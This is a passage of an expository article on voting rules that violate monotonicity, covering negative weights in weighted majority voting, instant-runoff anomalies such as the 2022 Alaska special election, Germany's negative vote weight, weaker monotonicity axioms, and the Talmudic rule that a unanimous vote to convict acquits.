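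Each voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, but the voter's influence also depends on who else is in the group. With competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights make the third voter a dictator. If the first voter improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes simple majority, although the other two voters' weights have not changed.

If the group is wary of change, or thinks before anyone votes that a proposal is probably wrong, it can keep the same weights and require more than a bare majority of the total weight. Shapley and Grofman mention reluctance to amend a constitution as one reason to do so.

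As long as every voter is right at least half the time, no weight is negative and the best rule is monotone. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote in favour counts as evidence against the proposal. Strnad (2025) notes in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that such votes are as informative as those of a voter whose accuracy is equally far above one half. Seven independent voters who are each right about 27% of the time produce a correct majority only 9% of the time, so the best rule for them is minority rule, which does the opposite of what the majority wants and is right 91% of the time.

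The best rule can be monotone even when a voter has a negative weight. Suppose three voters are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. Voter 1 outweighs the other two combined, since 2.20 is more than 0.41 + 0.85, so the best rule is to follow voter 1. This rule is monotone, it is right 90% of the time, and voter 3's ballot has no effect. A simple majority that counts voter 3's ballot in reverse would be right only 83% of the time.

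The negative weight makes a difference if voter 1 is right 70% of the time instead of 90%. The weights are then 0.85, 0.41 and −0.85, and the outcomes are as follows:

| Supporters | Supporters' weights minus opponents' weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | −0.41 | reject |
| 1 | 1.29 | accept |
| 2 | 0.41 | accept |
| 3 | −2.10 | reject |
| 1, 2 | 2.10 | accept |
| 1, 3 | −0.41 | reject |
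| 2, 3 | −1.29 | reject |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.41 | accept |

Simple majority with voter 3's ballot reversed is right 74.2% of the time. Under this rule, a proposal that only voter 1 supports passes, but it fails if voter 3 supports it too. The best monotone rule, a dictatorship of voter 1, is right 70% of the time, and ordinary simple majority is right only 55.8% of the time. If accuracy is all that matters and the four assumptions hold, the group should use the non-monotone rule.

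The effect is more extreme in an example from *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), where one expert is right 60% of the time and the other 10%. The best rule is the anti-dictatorship described earlier, which ignores the first expert and does the opposite of what the second says. It is right 90% of the time.

### Who could justify a negative weight?

Someone who knows nothing about a question should be right about half the time, which gives their vote a weight of zero. A voter who is right only 30% of the time must be consistently drawing the wrong conclusion from real information or relying on a source that misleads. Evidence that voters lack knowledge is therefore no reason to reverse their ballots.

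Evidence of consistent error is hard to get. Shapley and Grofman point out that on some questions, such as whether the price of gold will rise tomorrow, a group can compare past predictions with the results. But a short record is weak evidence. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin gets three or fewer out of ten right about 17% of the time, so in a large group many people with a poor record are just unlucky. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) considers groups that must estimate competence from a record. A frequentist approach, which uses the record alone, does not yield an optimal rule, while a Bayesian approach does but has to start from a prior belief about how competent the voters are.

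Without a record, the group might ask members to rate each other, or measure how often each of them agrees with the majority. Shapley and Grofman discuss both methods and report that, under reasonable assumptions, the second approximates the ideal weights well. Using it to assign negative weights would be alarming in politics, because the group would count a member's dissent as support for the majority's position if that member had sided with the majority on only 30% of past votes. That might be sensible if the majority were usually right about a factual question, but a permanent minority may want something else. Shapley and Grofman say their models do not apply where people's aims differ too much for them to agree on the criteria of choice.

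Suppose the group knows that voter 3 is right 30% of the time. If voter 3 shares the group's goal and learns this too, the obvious response is to vote the other way. Voter 3's ballot is then right 70% of the time and deserves a positive weight. Simple majority now reaches 74.2% accuracy, the same as when the group reversed voter 3's ballot, without breaking monotonicity. Strnad assumes that voters can judge their own accuracy, and infers that nobody will cast a vote with less than an even chance of being right.

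If the group keeps the reversal and voter 3 also switches, the two changes cancel out. Voter 3's original judgment then counts as it stands, and accuracy falls to 55.8%, which is worse than letting voter 1 decide alone. The same thing happens if voter 3 rejects the group's assessment and marks the opposite box to get round the reversal. Reversal works only if voter 3 keeps reporting uncorrected first impressions, which is possible. *First and second best voting rules in committees* finds that when members have common preferences but different abilities, the optimal weighted rule makes it rational for them to vote according to their true opinions. But voter 3 would have to understand the rule, accept a humiliating estimate of their ability, and keep voting for proposals that seem good while knowing that each such vote counts against the proposal.

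A group that will not reverse anyone's ballot can set a minimum weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) restricts weights to values of at least 1, so that every voter has some say. In the example with competences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, giving voter 3 a weight of zero instead of a negative one lowers accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. That loss seems small enough to accept in order to never count a colleague's support against a proposal, although someone running a panel of anonymous forecasters with long, scored records might reasonably disagree.

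This calculation assumes that voters' errors are independent, because otherwise the group cannot simply multiply their odds together. When errors are correlated, a non-monotone rule can be best even if every voter is right more often than not, and Shapley and Grofman describe a group that is always wrong when it is unanimous.

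## Elections in which a candidate loses by gaining votes

Instant-runoff voting is the best-known rule in public use that violates monotonicity. Australia uses it for single-member seats, and Maine, Alaska and some US cities use it under the name ranked-choice voting. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate with more than half of the first places wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority.

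Suppose 39 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 26 rank them C, A, B. C has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 65 votes to 35. If ten of the 35 move A from the bottom of their ballots to the top, B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated instead, and C beats A by 51 votes to 49.

| Candidate | First places | Final round | First places after the switch | Final round after the switch |
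|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 65 | 49 | 49 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 25 | out |
| C | 26 | out | 26 | 51 |

The switch narrowed C's lead over A among all 100 voters from 61–39 to 51–49, but it also eliminated B, the only rival A could beat. If eight or fewer voters move A to the top, A still meets B in the final and wins. If twelve or more do, A wins a majority in the first round. C is certain to win only if exactly ten do, because nine would leave B and C tied for last place and eleven would leave A and C tied in the final.

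FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV*, a defence of the rule by a US group that campaigns for it, argues that A loses because B lost votes, not because A gained them. C would also have won if the ten voters had stayed at home or moved to a fourth candidate. This is correct, and it follows that new voters who rank A first can never hurt A, because their ballots stay with A while A is in the race and don't change any rival's total. But monotonicity concerns voters who move A up on their existing ballots, and a voter who ranks someone else first, as the ten did, cannot move A to the top without taking a first-place vote from that rival.

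### Smith's theorem

A scoring rule gives candidates points for their places on each ballot and elects whoever has the most. Plurality voting is the simplest case, with one point for first place and none for the rest. A scoring rule is monotone as long as a higher place never earns fewer points, because moving the winner up a ballot then cannot lower the winner's score or raise a rival's.

With three or more candidates, every rule that repeatedly drops the candidate with the lowest score and recounts the ballots violates monotonicity, whatever points it assigns to each rank. Instant runoff is the version that uses plurality scores. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*, trace the general result to a 1973 paper by Smith.

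The Borda count shows how this works. With three candidates it gives two points for first place and one for second. Suppose eleven voters have these rankings:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

Before the change, A has 12 Borda points, B has 11 and C has 10. Eliminating the lowest scorer removes C, and A then beats B by seven votes to four. After the last two voters raise A in their rankings, the scores are 14, 9 and 10, so B is eliminated instead and C beats A by six votes to five. The ordinary Borda count elects A both times.

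Nanson's rule, which dates from 1883, also uses Borda scores, but in each round it drops every candidate at or below the average. The average here is 11, so the rule drops B and C together and A wins, both before and after the change. Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that Nanson's rule never violates monotonicity with three candidates, though it can with more.

Two-round presidential elections, in which the top two candidates meet in a second vote, have the same weakness. With three candidates, they give the same result as instant runoff if voters keep the same rankings in both rounds. Felsenthal and Nurmi count 40 countries that elect presidents this way, including France and Brazil.

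### How often it happens

Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, works out when a three-candidate instant-runoff election is open to this failure, assuming that every voter ranks all three. One condition is that each candidate has more than a quarter of the first places. Call the winner A, the runner-up B and the third candidate C. After the switch from B to A, A must still have less than half of the first places, so B and C together have more than half. C must now be ahead of B, so C has more than a quarter. The switch did not change C's share, and A and B were both ahead of C before it, so all three started with more than a quarter. In the worked example C has 26 votes out of 100, just above a quarter. The lower rankings must also let A beat B in one final and lose to C in the other.

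How likely this is depends on assumptions about voters. Morton treats every division of the first places as equally likely and splits the second choices at random. In this model, extra support could defeat the winner in 2.1% of elections. The reverse failure, in which a losing candidate would have won with less support, is possible in 1.1%. In an older model that treats every combination of ballot totals as equally likely, Lepelley and colleagues found that the first kind of failure was possible in 4.5% of elections. Morton thinks the newer model is more realistic because it produces more outright majorities. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) surveys other models of three-candidate races. Their estimates range from under 1% to 6.9%, but reach as high as 51% when all three candidates are nearly tied.

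Models like these tend to overstate the problem because they produce more evenly divided electorates than real life does. Several places now publish complete ballot records, and researchers have written programs that search them for a set of ballots on which ranking the winner higher would have made that candidate lose, or ranking a loser lower would have made that candidate win. The two other main studies are Graham-Squire and McCune's *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) and McCune and Wilson's *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024).

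| Study | Elections | More support would defeat a winner | Less support would elect a loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 in the US, all without a first-round majority | 3 (1.6%) | 2 (1.1%) |
| McCune and Wilson | 361 for a single post: US and Scottish elections and the American Psychological Association | 5 (1.4%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| McCune and Graham-Squire | 1,079 Scottish local elections | 23 (2.1%) | 17 (1.6%) |

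The percentages are not directly comparable because the first study leaves out elections that someone won in the first round, where no failure is possible. It estimates that there were 100 or more of these. The studies also share some elections. The programs may have missed cases, although the Scottish team also checked every count by hand and found no more.

All but 30 of the 1,079 Scottish elections used a related rule, the single transferable vote, to fill several seats at once. This rule also passes on the surplus votes of candidates who have already won. A small change in a surplus can alter who takes the last seat, so monotonicity can fail in more ways. Of the 30 elections for a single seat, one was open to a monotonicity failure. In that election, a 2017 by-election in Perth, Coates won but would have lost to Barrett if 151 people who voted only for Leitch had put Coates first and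 Leitch second.

Close contests are much more vulnerable to anomalies. In 43 of the Scottish multi-seat elections, three candidates were within about 5% of one another at some stage, with a seat at stake between them. McCune and Graham-Squire found anomalies of some kind in 13 of these, including cases where voters would have done better by not voting.

If extra support can defeat a winner once three candidates are left, that winner already loses a two-way comparison with one of the others, and so is not a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) has the latest US figures, covering 538 ranked-choice elections. Two had no Condorcet winner, and instant runoff did not elect the Condorcet winner in two more. By this rough check, at most four of the 538, or 0.7%, could have had this failure at the three-candidate stage.

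Two-round elections may violate monotonicity more often. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an estimate by Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu that 20% of past French presidential elections were probably vulnerable to monotonicity failure. The estimate does not use full rankings, because French voters mark only one name in each round.

Failures of participation can be more common. In the 2023 election for Minneapolis's Ward 8, Jenkins beat Stevenson by 3,894 votes to 3,856 after White was eliminated. If 3,000 more people had voted, all ranking White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last, Jenkins would have been eliminated instead and Stevenson would have won. McCune and Wilson found that in 12 of their 361 elections (3.3%), extra ballots could likewise have elected the candidate they ranked last.

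### Alaska, August 2022

The most prominent case so far is the special election for Alaska's only US House seat after Don Young died. It was the state's first ranked-choice election, and *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) puts the turnout at about 190,000. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin.

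In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) asked what would have happened if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. The totals below follow from their ballot counts.

| Candidate | First places | Final round | First places with 6,000 more for Peltola | Final round with 6,000 more for Peltola |
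|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 91,266 | 81,799 | 85,451 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 86,026 | 52,973 | out |
| Begich | 53,810 | out | 53,810 | 87,859 |

The same counts show that Peltola would have lost if between 5,164 and 8,407 of Palin's voters had switched to her. With fewer switches, Begich would still have dropped out first, and with more, Peltola would have beaten him.

The reason is that Begich was the Condorcet winner. Voters preferred him to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, but too few ranked him first for him to survive the first round. Peltola could win only if Palin survived instead. The election was also an example of the no-show paradox. If 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Begich would have won, giving them their second choice instead of their third.

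### Negative vote weight in Germany

Parties can also lose by gaining votes, even under rules that eliminate no one. In elections to the German Bundestag, each voter has a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second vote for a party. Under the law in force until December 2011, the second votes fixed each party's number of seats nationally, and a further calculation divided those seats among the party's lists in the states (Länder). A party's constituency victories in a state counted towards its share there, but if it won more constituencies than that share, it kept the extra seats, called overhang seats.

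In 2005 one constituency in Saxony voted later than the rest of Germany. According to Democracy International, the Christian Democrats (CDU) had already won 13 constituencies in the state, but their second votes entitled them to only ten seats there. Enough additional second votes would have raised the entitlement to 11, but Saxony would still have sent 13 CDU members. Because the party's national entitlement would have stayed about the same, the extra seat for Saxony would have come from the CDU's list in another state, leaving the party with one seat fewer overall. Democracy International reports that the CDU therefore asked its supporters to withhold their second votes.

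The Federal Constitutional Court noted in its 2008 ruling that the Social Democrats (SPD) could also have won one more Bundestag seat with about 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg. The court found negative voting weight unconstitutional and rejected the argument that the interests of the states justified it. It also denied that the effect was a rare exception, since it generally mattered whenever there were overhang seats, and the 2005 election had produced 16.

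The court nevertheless left the 2005 Bundestag in place and gave the legislature until June 2011 to change the law. It thought a shorter deadline would leave too little time to weigh the alternatives. The 2009 election therefore took place under rules the court had already found unconstitutional. Pehle (2008) asks in the subtitle of *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009* whether the two elections were unconstitutional and yet valid.

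The replacement law gave each state a number of seats that depended on how many people voted there. Extra votes for a party could therefore raise turnout enough to earn the state another seat, which might go to a competitor or come from the party's own list in another state. When the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, it pointed out that the legislature could have used population or the number of eligible voters instead, since neither depends on turnout.

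The court allowed rare and unavoidable exceptions, and it judged what was avoidable within the type of electoral system the legislature had chosen. Instant runoff might do better by that standard than the German laws did. Its failures seem to be rare, and by Smith's theorem no change to the scoring can remove them while the rule still drops the lowest scorer in each round. A legislature could avoid them by choosing another type of rule, so whether they count as unavoidable depends on how broadly one defines the system.

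### Whether it matters

Defenders of instant runoff point to the low rates. FairVote went further and said there was no evidence that the problem had ever played a role in an instant-runoff election. Ballot records from Burlington and Alaska have since made that claim hard to defend. In Burlington, Vermont, Kiss won the 2009 mayoral election but would have lost if 750 of Wright's voters had moved Kiss to the top. The city later repealed instant runoff. Even a rate of 1% or 2% adds up over many contests. McCune and Graham-Squire expect each type of anomaly to appear between 3 and 13 times in every round of Scottish local elections, which includes about 350 contests.

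The better defence is that voters can hardly exploit these failures. In a 2020 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Engardio lost to Melgar in the final after Nguyen was eliminated. Engardio would have won if some of his supporters had put Nguyen first, because Melgar would then have been eliminated instead and Engardio could have beaten Nguyen. But on the totals that Graham-Squire and McCune report, between 798 and 802 of them had to switch. With 797, Nguyen would only have tied with Melgar for second place, and with 803 the final would have been a tie. Nobody could organise such a precise switch in a secret ballot with more than 36,000 voters.

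FairVote makes a related point about the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who in 2008 urged conservative listeners to vote for Hillary Clinton in the Democratic primary. They could do so safely because John McCain had already secured the Republican nomination. Under instant runoff, a voter who wants to help a weak rival has to rank that rival above their own favourite, who may then be eliminated.

Alaska offers a test of whether voters try this. In November 2022 the same three candidates ran again for the same seat, along with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. The August ballots were a very good poll, and they showed that Palin's supporters could have elected Begich by ranking him first. Graham-Squire and McCune found little sign that Palin's or Begich's supporters changed their behaviour. Peltola won by a wider margin, this time as the Condorcet winner, and none of the earlier failures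 recurred.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, reply that votes can shift this way without anyone planning it. Debates, endorsements, scandals and advertisements change votes all the time, and the 6,000 Palin voters in the Alaska example could have changed their minds in the last days of the campaign. The opposite may even have happened. If 6,000 people who had meant to rank Peltola first and Palin second decided in the final week to vote only for Palin, then Peltola won because she lost their support, and Begich would have won if she had kept it. The ballots cannot show whether this happened, because they record only what voters wanted when they voted.

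This seems right, so the difficulty of manipulation settles only part of the matter. Still, it shows only that such a shift was possible, not that it occurred. Voters would also have had to move in the right numbers and mainly between Peltola and Palin, whereas a real campaign moves voters in several directions at once. The Scottish results suggest another effect on campaigning. In a 2022 election in the Highland council area, Labour would have gained a seat if some voters had ranked the winning Green candidate higher, so Labour could have helped itself by canvassing for the Greens if it had known where.

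Morton defends the rule on different grounds. In a three-candidate race, a failure can occur only if there is no Condorcet winner or if the Condorcet winner has less than a third of the first-place votes. In the second case, changing the lower rankings of the elected candidate's own supporters could remove the Condorcet winner without affecting the count. Morton concludes that the electorate has no clear favourite, so any method would give a debatable result. This fits Minneapolis's Ward 2 in 2021, where there was no Condorcet winner and the election was open to failure in both directions. It fits Alaska less well, because it would have taken a large change there to stop Begich from being the Condorcet winner: about 18,800 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola, Begich, Palin would have had to prefer Palin to Begich.

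The remaining defence of instant runoff is that its monotonicity failures are worth accepting for a more important benefit. FairVote's main example is later-no-harm, which means that ranking a second choice can never hurt a voter's first choice. Instant runoff has this property because it counts a ballot's lower choices only after the higher ones have been eliminated. Without later-no-harm, voters have a reason to list only their favourite. Plurality voting has the property and is monotone, but only because it ignores everything below first place. A minor candidate can therefore split the majority's vote so that the candidate the majority likes least wins.

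Fox and Bruyns provide some evidence of what can be lost by choosing a monotone rule. They applied five versions of the Borda count, all monotone, to the ballots from 421 US elections. The best-known objection to the Borda count is that it can reject a candidate with a majority of first places, but this happened rarely or never, depending on the version. However, there were more elections under the Borda versions than under instant runoff in which some voters could have got a better result by ranking fewer candidates or by moving a compromise candidate to the top. Ordinary voters can understand and use these tactics without knowing the totals to within five votes.

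Felsenthal and Nurmi are not persuaded by such trade-offs. They regard monotonicity failure as the most serious defect a voting procedure can have, and suggest that procedures with this defect should perhaps be rejected outright. That seems too strict for elections with several candidates, because the failures are rare and the alternatives have drawbacks of their own. The case for strictness is stronger for a vote on a single proposal. With only two options, a non-monotone rule cannot make up for the defect by reducing vote splitting or protecting second choices.

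## Weaker versions of monotonicity for elections

Rejecting every election method that ever violates monotonicity would rule out instant runoff and two-round elections, so some social choice theorists have proposed weaker conditions that allow certain violations but not others, and some have tried to repair the voting rules themselves.

### One-way monotonicity

Sanver and Zwicker (2006), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, consider a single voter who changes the winner from s to t by changing their ballot while all other ballots stay the same. Two-way monotonicity requires the voter to have ranked s above t on the first ballot and t above s on the second. One-way monotonicity requires at least one of these, so it excludes only the perverse case in which the voter ranked t above s on the ballot that elected s and s above t on the ballot that elected t.

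Two-way monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness. Suppose a voter's first ballot elects s and switching to the second elects t. If the first ballot is honest and ranks t above s, the voter gains by switching, so under a strategy-proof rule the first ballot must rank s above t. By the same argument with the ballots exchanged, the second must rank t above s. With three or more possible winners, two-way monotonicity is as restrictive as Maskin monotonicity, and only dictatorships satisfy it.

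One-way monotonicity allows a voter to gain by lying, provided that the opposite lie would give a worse result. Suppose that in a plurality vote, four of eight voters put x first, three put y first, and the last ranks z, y, x. Ties between x and y go to y. Then x wins, but if the last voter moves y to the top, y ties with x and wins. The voter ranked y above x on both ballots, so plurality voting violates two-way monotonicity. It satisfies the one-way condition because a voter who truly ranked y first would make x win instead by voting for z. Sanver and Zwicker regard such opportunities for lying as a drawback that comes with responding to honest votes.

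Every scoring rule is one-way monotone if a fixed order breaks its ties. Suppose s is winning and a voter moves s from below t to above t. The old ballot gave s no more points than t, and the new one gives s no fewer than t, so t cannot gain on s or overtake it.

When a voter only raises the winner, the condition means that the winner cannot lose to a candidate it has just passed on that ballot. Instant runoff violates this. In an example from Sanver and Zwicker, seven voters rank the candidates a, b, c, five rank them b, c, a, and five rank them c, a, b. Candidates b and c tie for last place and both drop out, so a wins. If one of b's voters now moves a to the top, only b drops out, and a loses by nine votes to eight to c, which it has just passed on that voter's ballot. Handling the tie differently would not help. If only b dropped out, the failure would come one switch earlier.

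One-way monotonicity neither implies the ordinary axiom nor follows from it. For example, the Copeland rule is monotone but not one-way monotone. With four or more candidates and enough voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates the one-way condition. Sanver and Zwicker prove this by adapting Moulin's argument about participation. In the violation they find, a voter gets a better result by completely reversing an honest ballot.

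In the other direction, they construct a contrived rule for two voters that is one-way monotone but not monotone. When both voters rank the candidates a, t, s, the rule elects s. If one voter raises s to give a, s, t, the rule elects a. Here s loses because it was raised, which the one-way condition permits because a was above s on both ballots. But if both voters raise s in this way, t wins, although each voter has moved s above t. The condition does not rule this out because it applies only to changes in one ballot at a time. Scoring rules also satisfy a stronger version that covers changes by groups of voters.

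A rule can look good on such tests because it hardly responds to voters. Sanver and Zwicker give the example of a rule that elects everyone whom at least one voter puts first, with ties broken alphabetically. In a large electorate, the first candidate in the alphabet almost always wins, so voters can rarely gain from either a dishonest or an honest ballot. Sanver and Zwicker suggest that studies of how often voters can manipulate a rule should also count how often it rewards an honest ballot.

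### Adding winners until the rule is monotone

Another approach keeps the ordinary axiom and changes the rule. Tosunlu (2019), in *Recovering non-monotonicity problems of voting rules*, defines the minimal monotone extension, an idea developed further with Umut Keskin and Remzi Sanver. The extension keeps every winner under the original rule and adds only those that monotonicity requires, so it may declare several winners.

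A losing candidate x joins the winners if x would have won had some voters ranked x lower and changed nothing else. This is necessary because any monotone rule that elects x with less support must also elect x with more. No further additions are needed, because if a winner x then rises in the rankings, the same lower rankings still justify including x.

*Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff* (Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu, 2022) gives an example with 93 voters. At first, 42 rank the candidates A > B > C, 27 rank them B > C > A, and 24 rank them C > A > B. Some of the 27 then move A from last place to first. The last column of this table applies the definition to this example.

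| Voters who moved A to the top | First places for A, B, C | Runoff rule elects | Minimal monotone extension elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42, 27, 24 | A, by 66 to 27 | A |
| 4 | 46, 23, 24 | C, by 47 to 46 | A and C |
| 5 | 47, 22, 24 | A, without a runoff | A |

In the second row, A joins C because A wins in the first row with less support. B does not join, because if some voters ranked B lower, B would still have at most 23 first places and would not reach the final. The same check adds nobody in the other two rows.

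The repair changes only one row, but it leaves two winners for one office. Using the result of the final to break the tie would elect C and bring back the original failure. Tosunlu therefore also looks for winners that the extended rule can drop without violating monotonicity. In the second row, the rule must keep A but can drop C. If even one voter ranked C lower, A would win, so monotonicity doesn't require C to win here. A monotone rule could then elect A alone in all three rows.

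Tosunlu shows that the runoff rule has exactly one smallest repair of this kind, which is no coarser than the runoff, and proposes using it instead. The repaired rule would be hard to explain to C's supporters, because C would have beaten A in the final by 47 votes to 46.

Tosunlu also discusses measuring how non-monotone a rule is by how far it diverges from its extension. By this measure, a rule that needs an extra winner for only a few combinations of ballots is closer to being monotone than one that needs extra winners for many. Erdem and Sanver (2005), in *Minimal monotonic extensions of scoring rules*, had already used minimal extensions to make scoring rules satisfy Maskin monotonicity. The bounds on those extensions depend on which candidates score above a critical level.

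### Committees and the single transferable vote

When voters fill several seats at once, the axiom can be weakened to let one winner lose a seat as long as another keeps theirs, which would make no sense for a single office. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (Aziz and Lee, 2017) sets out a series of such conditions. Each concerns a single voter who moves a winning candidate c up the ballot and leaves the other candidates in the same order.

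| Condition | What must happen when c rises |
|---|---|
| Candidate monotonicity | c keeps a seat |
| Non-crossing candidate monotonicity | c keeps a seat if c has not passed another winner |
| Weak candidate monotonicity | at least one of the original winners keeps a seat |

A fourth condition, rank-respecting candidate monotonicity, protects c if the other winners' ranks stay the same. It differs from the non-crossing condition only when ballots may contain ties.

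None of these conditions requires every winner to keep their seat. If c passes another winner, d, on a ballot, d has lost support and may reasonably lose a seat. The non-crossing condition even allows c to lose a seat in such cases. This makes some sense under a proportional rule, where the votes that elect one member count for less in electing the next. If d now needs support from other voters, they may be voters c was relying on.

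Aziz and Lee call the non-crossing and weak conditions extremely weak, yet the single transferable vote violates both, because the conditions also apply to elections with one seat. In such an election, the winner who gains support has no other winner to pass, and no other winner could stay, so all the conditions reduce to ordinary monotonicity. The single transferable vote with one seat is instant runoff, which violates ordinary monotonicity.

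This argument proves less about elections for several seats. The weak condition still holds if a winner gains support and, as a result, loses the last seat while the other winners keep theirs. A five-seat election could therefore meet the condition and still produce the kind of result that candidates complain about. The non-crossing condition seems the better safeguard because it protects the candidate who gained the support.

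Reformers have put up with these failures because the single transferable vote gives solid coalitions their share of seats. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, though they may order those candidates differently. With 100 voters and three seats, a group of 52 who rank one party's candidates above all others is sure of two seats if the party has at least two candidates. In 1997 Douglas Woodall, who named mono-raise, called it a major unsolved problem whether any rule could be more monotone and still keep the important political features of the single transferable vote. Aziz and Lee's rule gives solid coalitions a stronger guarantee and satisfies some of the monotonicity conditions that the single transferable vote violates.

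How much protection winners need may depend on what the committee is for. *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, 2019) considers ballots on which voters mark every candidate they approve of. Suppose a voter who approved of none of a group of winners now approves of all of them. The paper's strong condition requires the whole group to stay elected, while its weak condition requires only that at least one member stay.

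They prefer the strong condition for choosing the finalists in a competition, since extra support for several of the best entries is no reason to drop any of them. They think the weak condition is enough for choosing films to show on a flight, because a passenger who likes several films needs only one, and dropping another may make room for something that suits a passenger who had nothing to watch. They also prove that some of their monotonicity conditions conflict with perfect representation, which requires the rule, whenever possible, to choose a committee in which every member represents an equal number of voters who approve of them.

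### Which candidate may replace the winner

*A stability property in social choice theory* (Campbell, Kelly and Qi, 2018) limits how the winner can change when one voter swaps two adjacent candidates. Under its stability condition, if x wins and a voter who ranks y immediately below x swaps the two, the new winner must be x or y. Electing a third candidate would be odd, since the swap changes only how that voter ranks x against y.

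Instant runoff can do that. Suppose nine voters rank three candidates. Four put z first, two rank them y, x, z, two rank them x, z, y, and one ranks them x, y, z. Candidate y drops out and x beats z by five votes to four. If the last voter swaps x and y, x drops out instead and z beats y by six votes to three. The voter moved y above x to help y, but the change made z, their last choice, win.

Plurality voting has a milder version of the problem. If x is the only candidate with the most first places, losing one vote can at worst leave x tied with a third candidate. The rule is therefore stable if it covers only elections with a unique plurality winner. Campbell and colleagues prove that no way of breaking ties keeps the rule stable once it must also choose a winner in tied elections. They obtain similar results for the Borda count and for rules based on two-way majority comparisons.

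Stability is strictly weaker than strategy-proofness, but it does not limit the failures that monotonicity excludes. It restricts what happens when the winner falls below a rival, not when the winner rises. Kelly (2018), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, gives the example of a rule that always elects the candidate whom voter 1 ranks last. The rule satisfies stability because voter 1 cannot rank the winner any lower and the other ballots have no effect. But if voter 1 raises the winner by one place, that candidate loses.

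*Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) gives a condition that closes this gap. When a candidate b rises on a ballot, the rule must choose the same winners as before, b alone, or the old winners together with b. If there is always one winner, this implies monotonicity, because b must still win if it was already winning, and stability, because only b and the old winner can win if b has just passed the old winner. Plurality voting with tie-breaking satisfies neither this condition nor stability, so the condition is demanding even for monotone rules.

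### What remains with only two options

Each of these weaker versions limits something different, and most of them require a third candidate or a second seat. In a vote on a single proposal, they either reduce to ordinary monotonicity or stop being useful.

| Proposal | What it limits | Effect in a yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|
| One-way monotonicity | the direction of the change: a winner cannot lose to a candidate it has just passed | the same as monotonicity |
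| Minimal monotone extension | the size of the repair: the rule adds only the winners it must | can produce ties between accepting and rejecting |
| Weak candidate monotonicity | who may be harmed: at least one winner keeps a seat | the same as monotonicity |
| Stability | who may replace a winner that falls one place: only the candidate now above it | no restriction |

With only two options, one-way monotonicity allows nothing that monotonicity forbids, because a voter can change a ballot only by reversing it. If the outcome changes, it moves either toward the option the voter now supports or away from it, and both conditions rule out the second case.

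The extension can make a yes-or-no rule almost useless. For example, a three-voter rule might accept a proposal only when exactly one voter supports it. When the proposal has one supporter, the extension must add rejection as a second outcome, because the original rule rejects the proposal when it has two supporters, even though fewer voters then favor rejection. When the proposal has two or three supporters, the extension must add acceptance, because the original rule accepts it with only one. The extended rule therefore produces a tie for seven of the eight possible coalitions of supporters, and its only clear decision is to reject a proposal that nobody supports.

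A weaker condition for yes-or-no votes must therefore limit something else. Gafni's bounded condition limits which groups can defeat an accepted proposal by joining its supporters.

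## Yes-or-no rules in which extra votes backfire

Yes-or-no rules under which an extra vote in favour can defeat a proposal are rare, but some have been used in practice. Under Talmudic law, a court could not convict a defendant of a capital crime if every judge voted to convict. Some referendums have a turnout quorum, so votes against a proposal can help it pass by raising turnout. Theorists who study how groups can hold logically consistent views also use a rule under which every extra vote reverses the outcome.

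### A conviction that fails because it is unanimous

The Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. Dewan writes in *When Consensus Acquits* that a majority of one was enough to acquit, but a conviction needed a majority of at least two. A conviction therefore took at least 13 votes. The Talmud also sets an upper limit on votes to convict. In Sanhedrin 17a, as translated in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, Rav Kahana states that if "all the judges saw fit to convict the defendant", they acquit him.

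| Judges voting to convict | Does the court convict? |
|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | no |
| 13 to 22 | yes |
| 23 | no |

The Talmud's reason is that the court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thought of an argument for the defendant. If all the judges already favoured conviction, nobody would look for such an argument, and the delay would serve no purpose. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the Middle Ages, applied the rule to a court whose judges all declared the defendant guilty at the start. Some judges had to argue for the defendant and be outvoted before the court could execute anyone.

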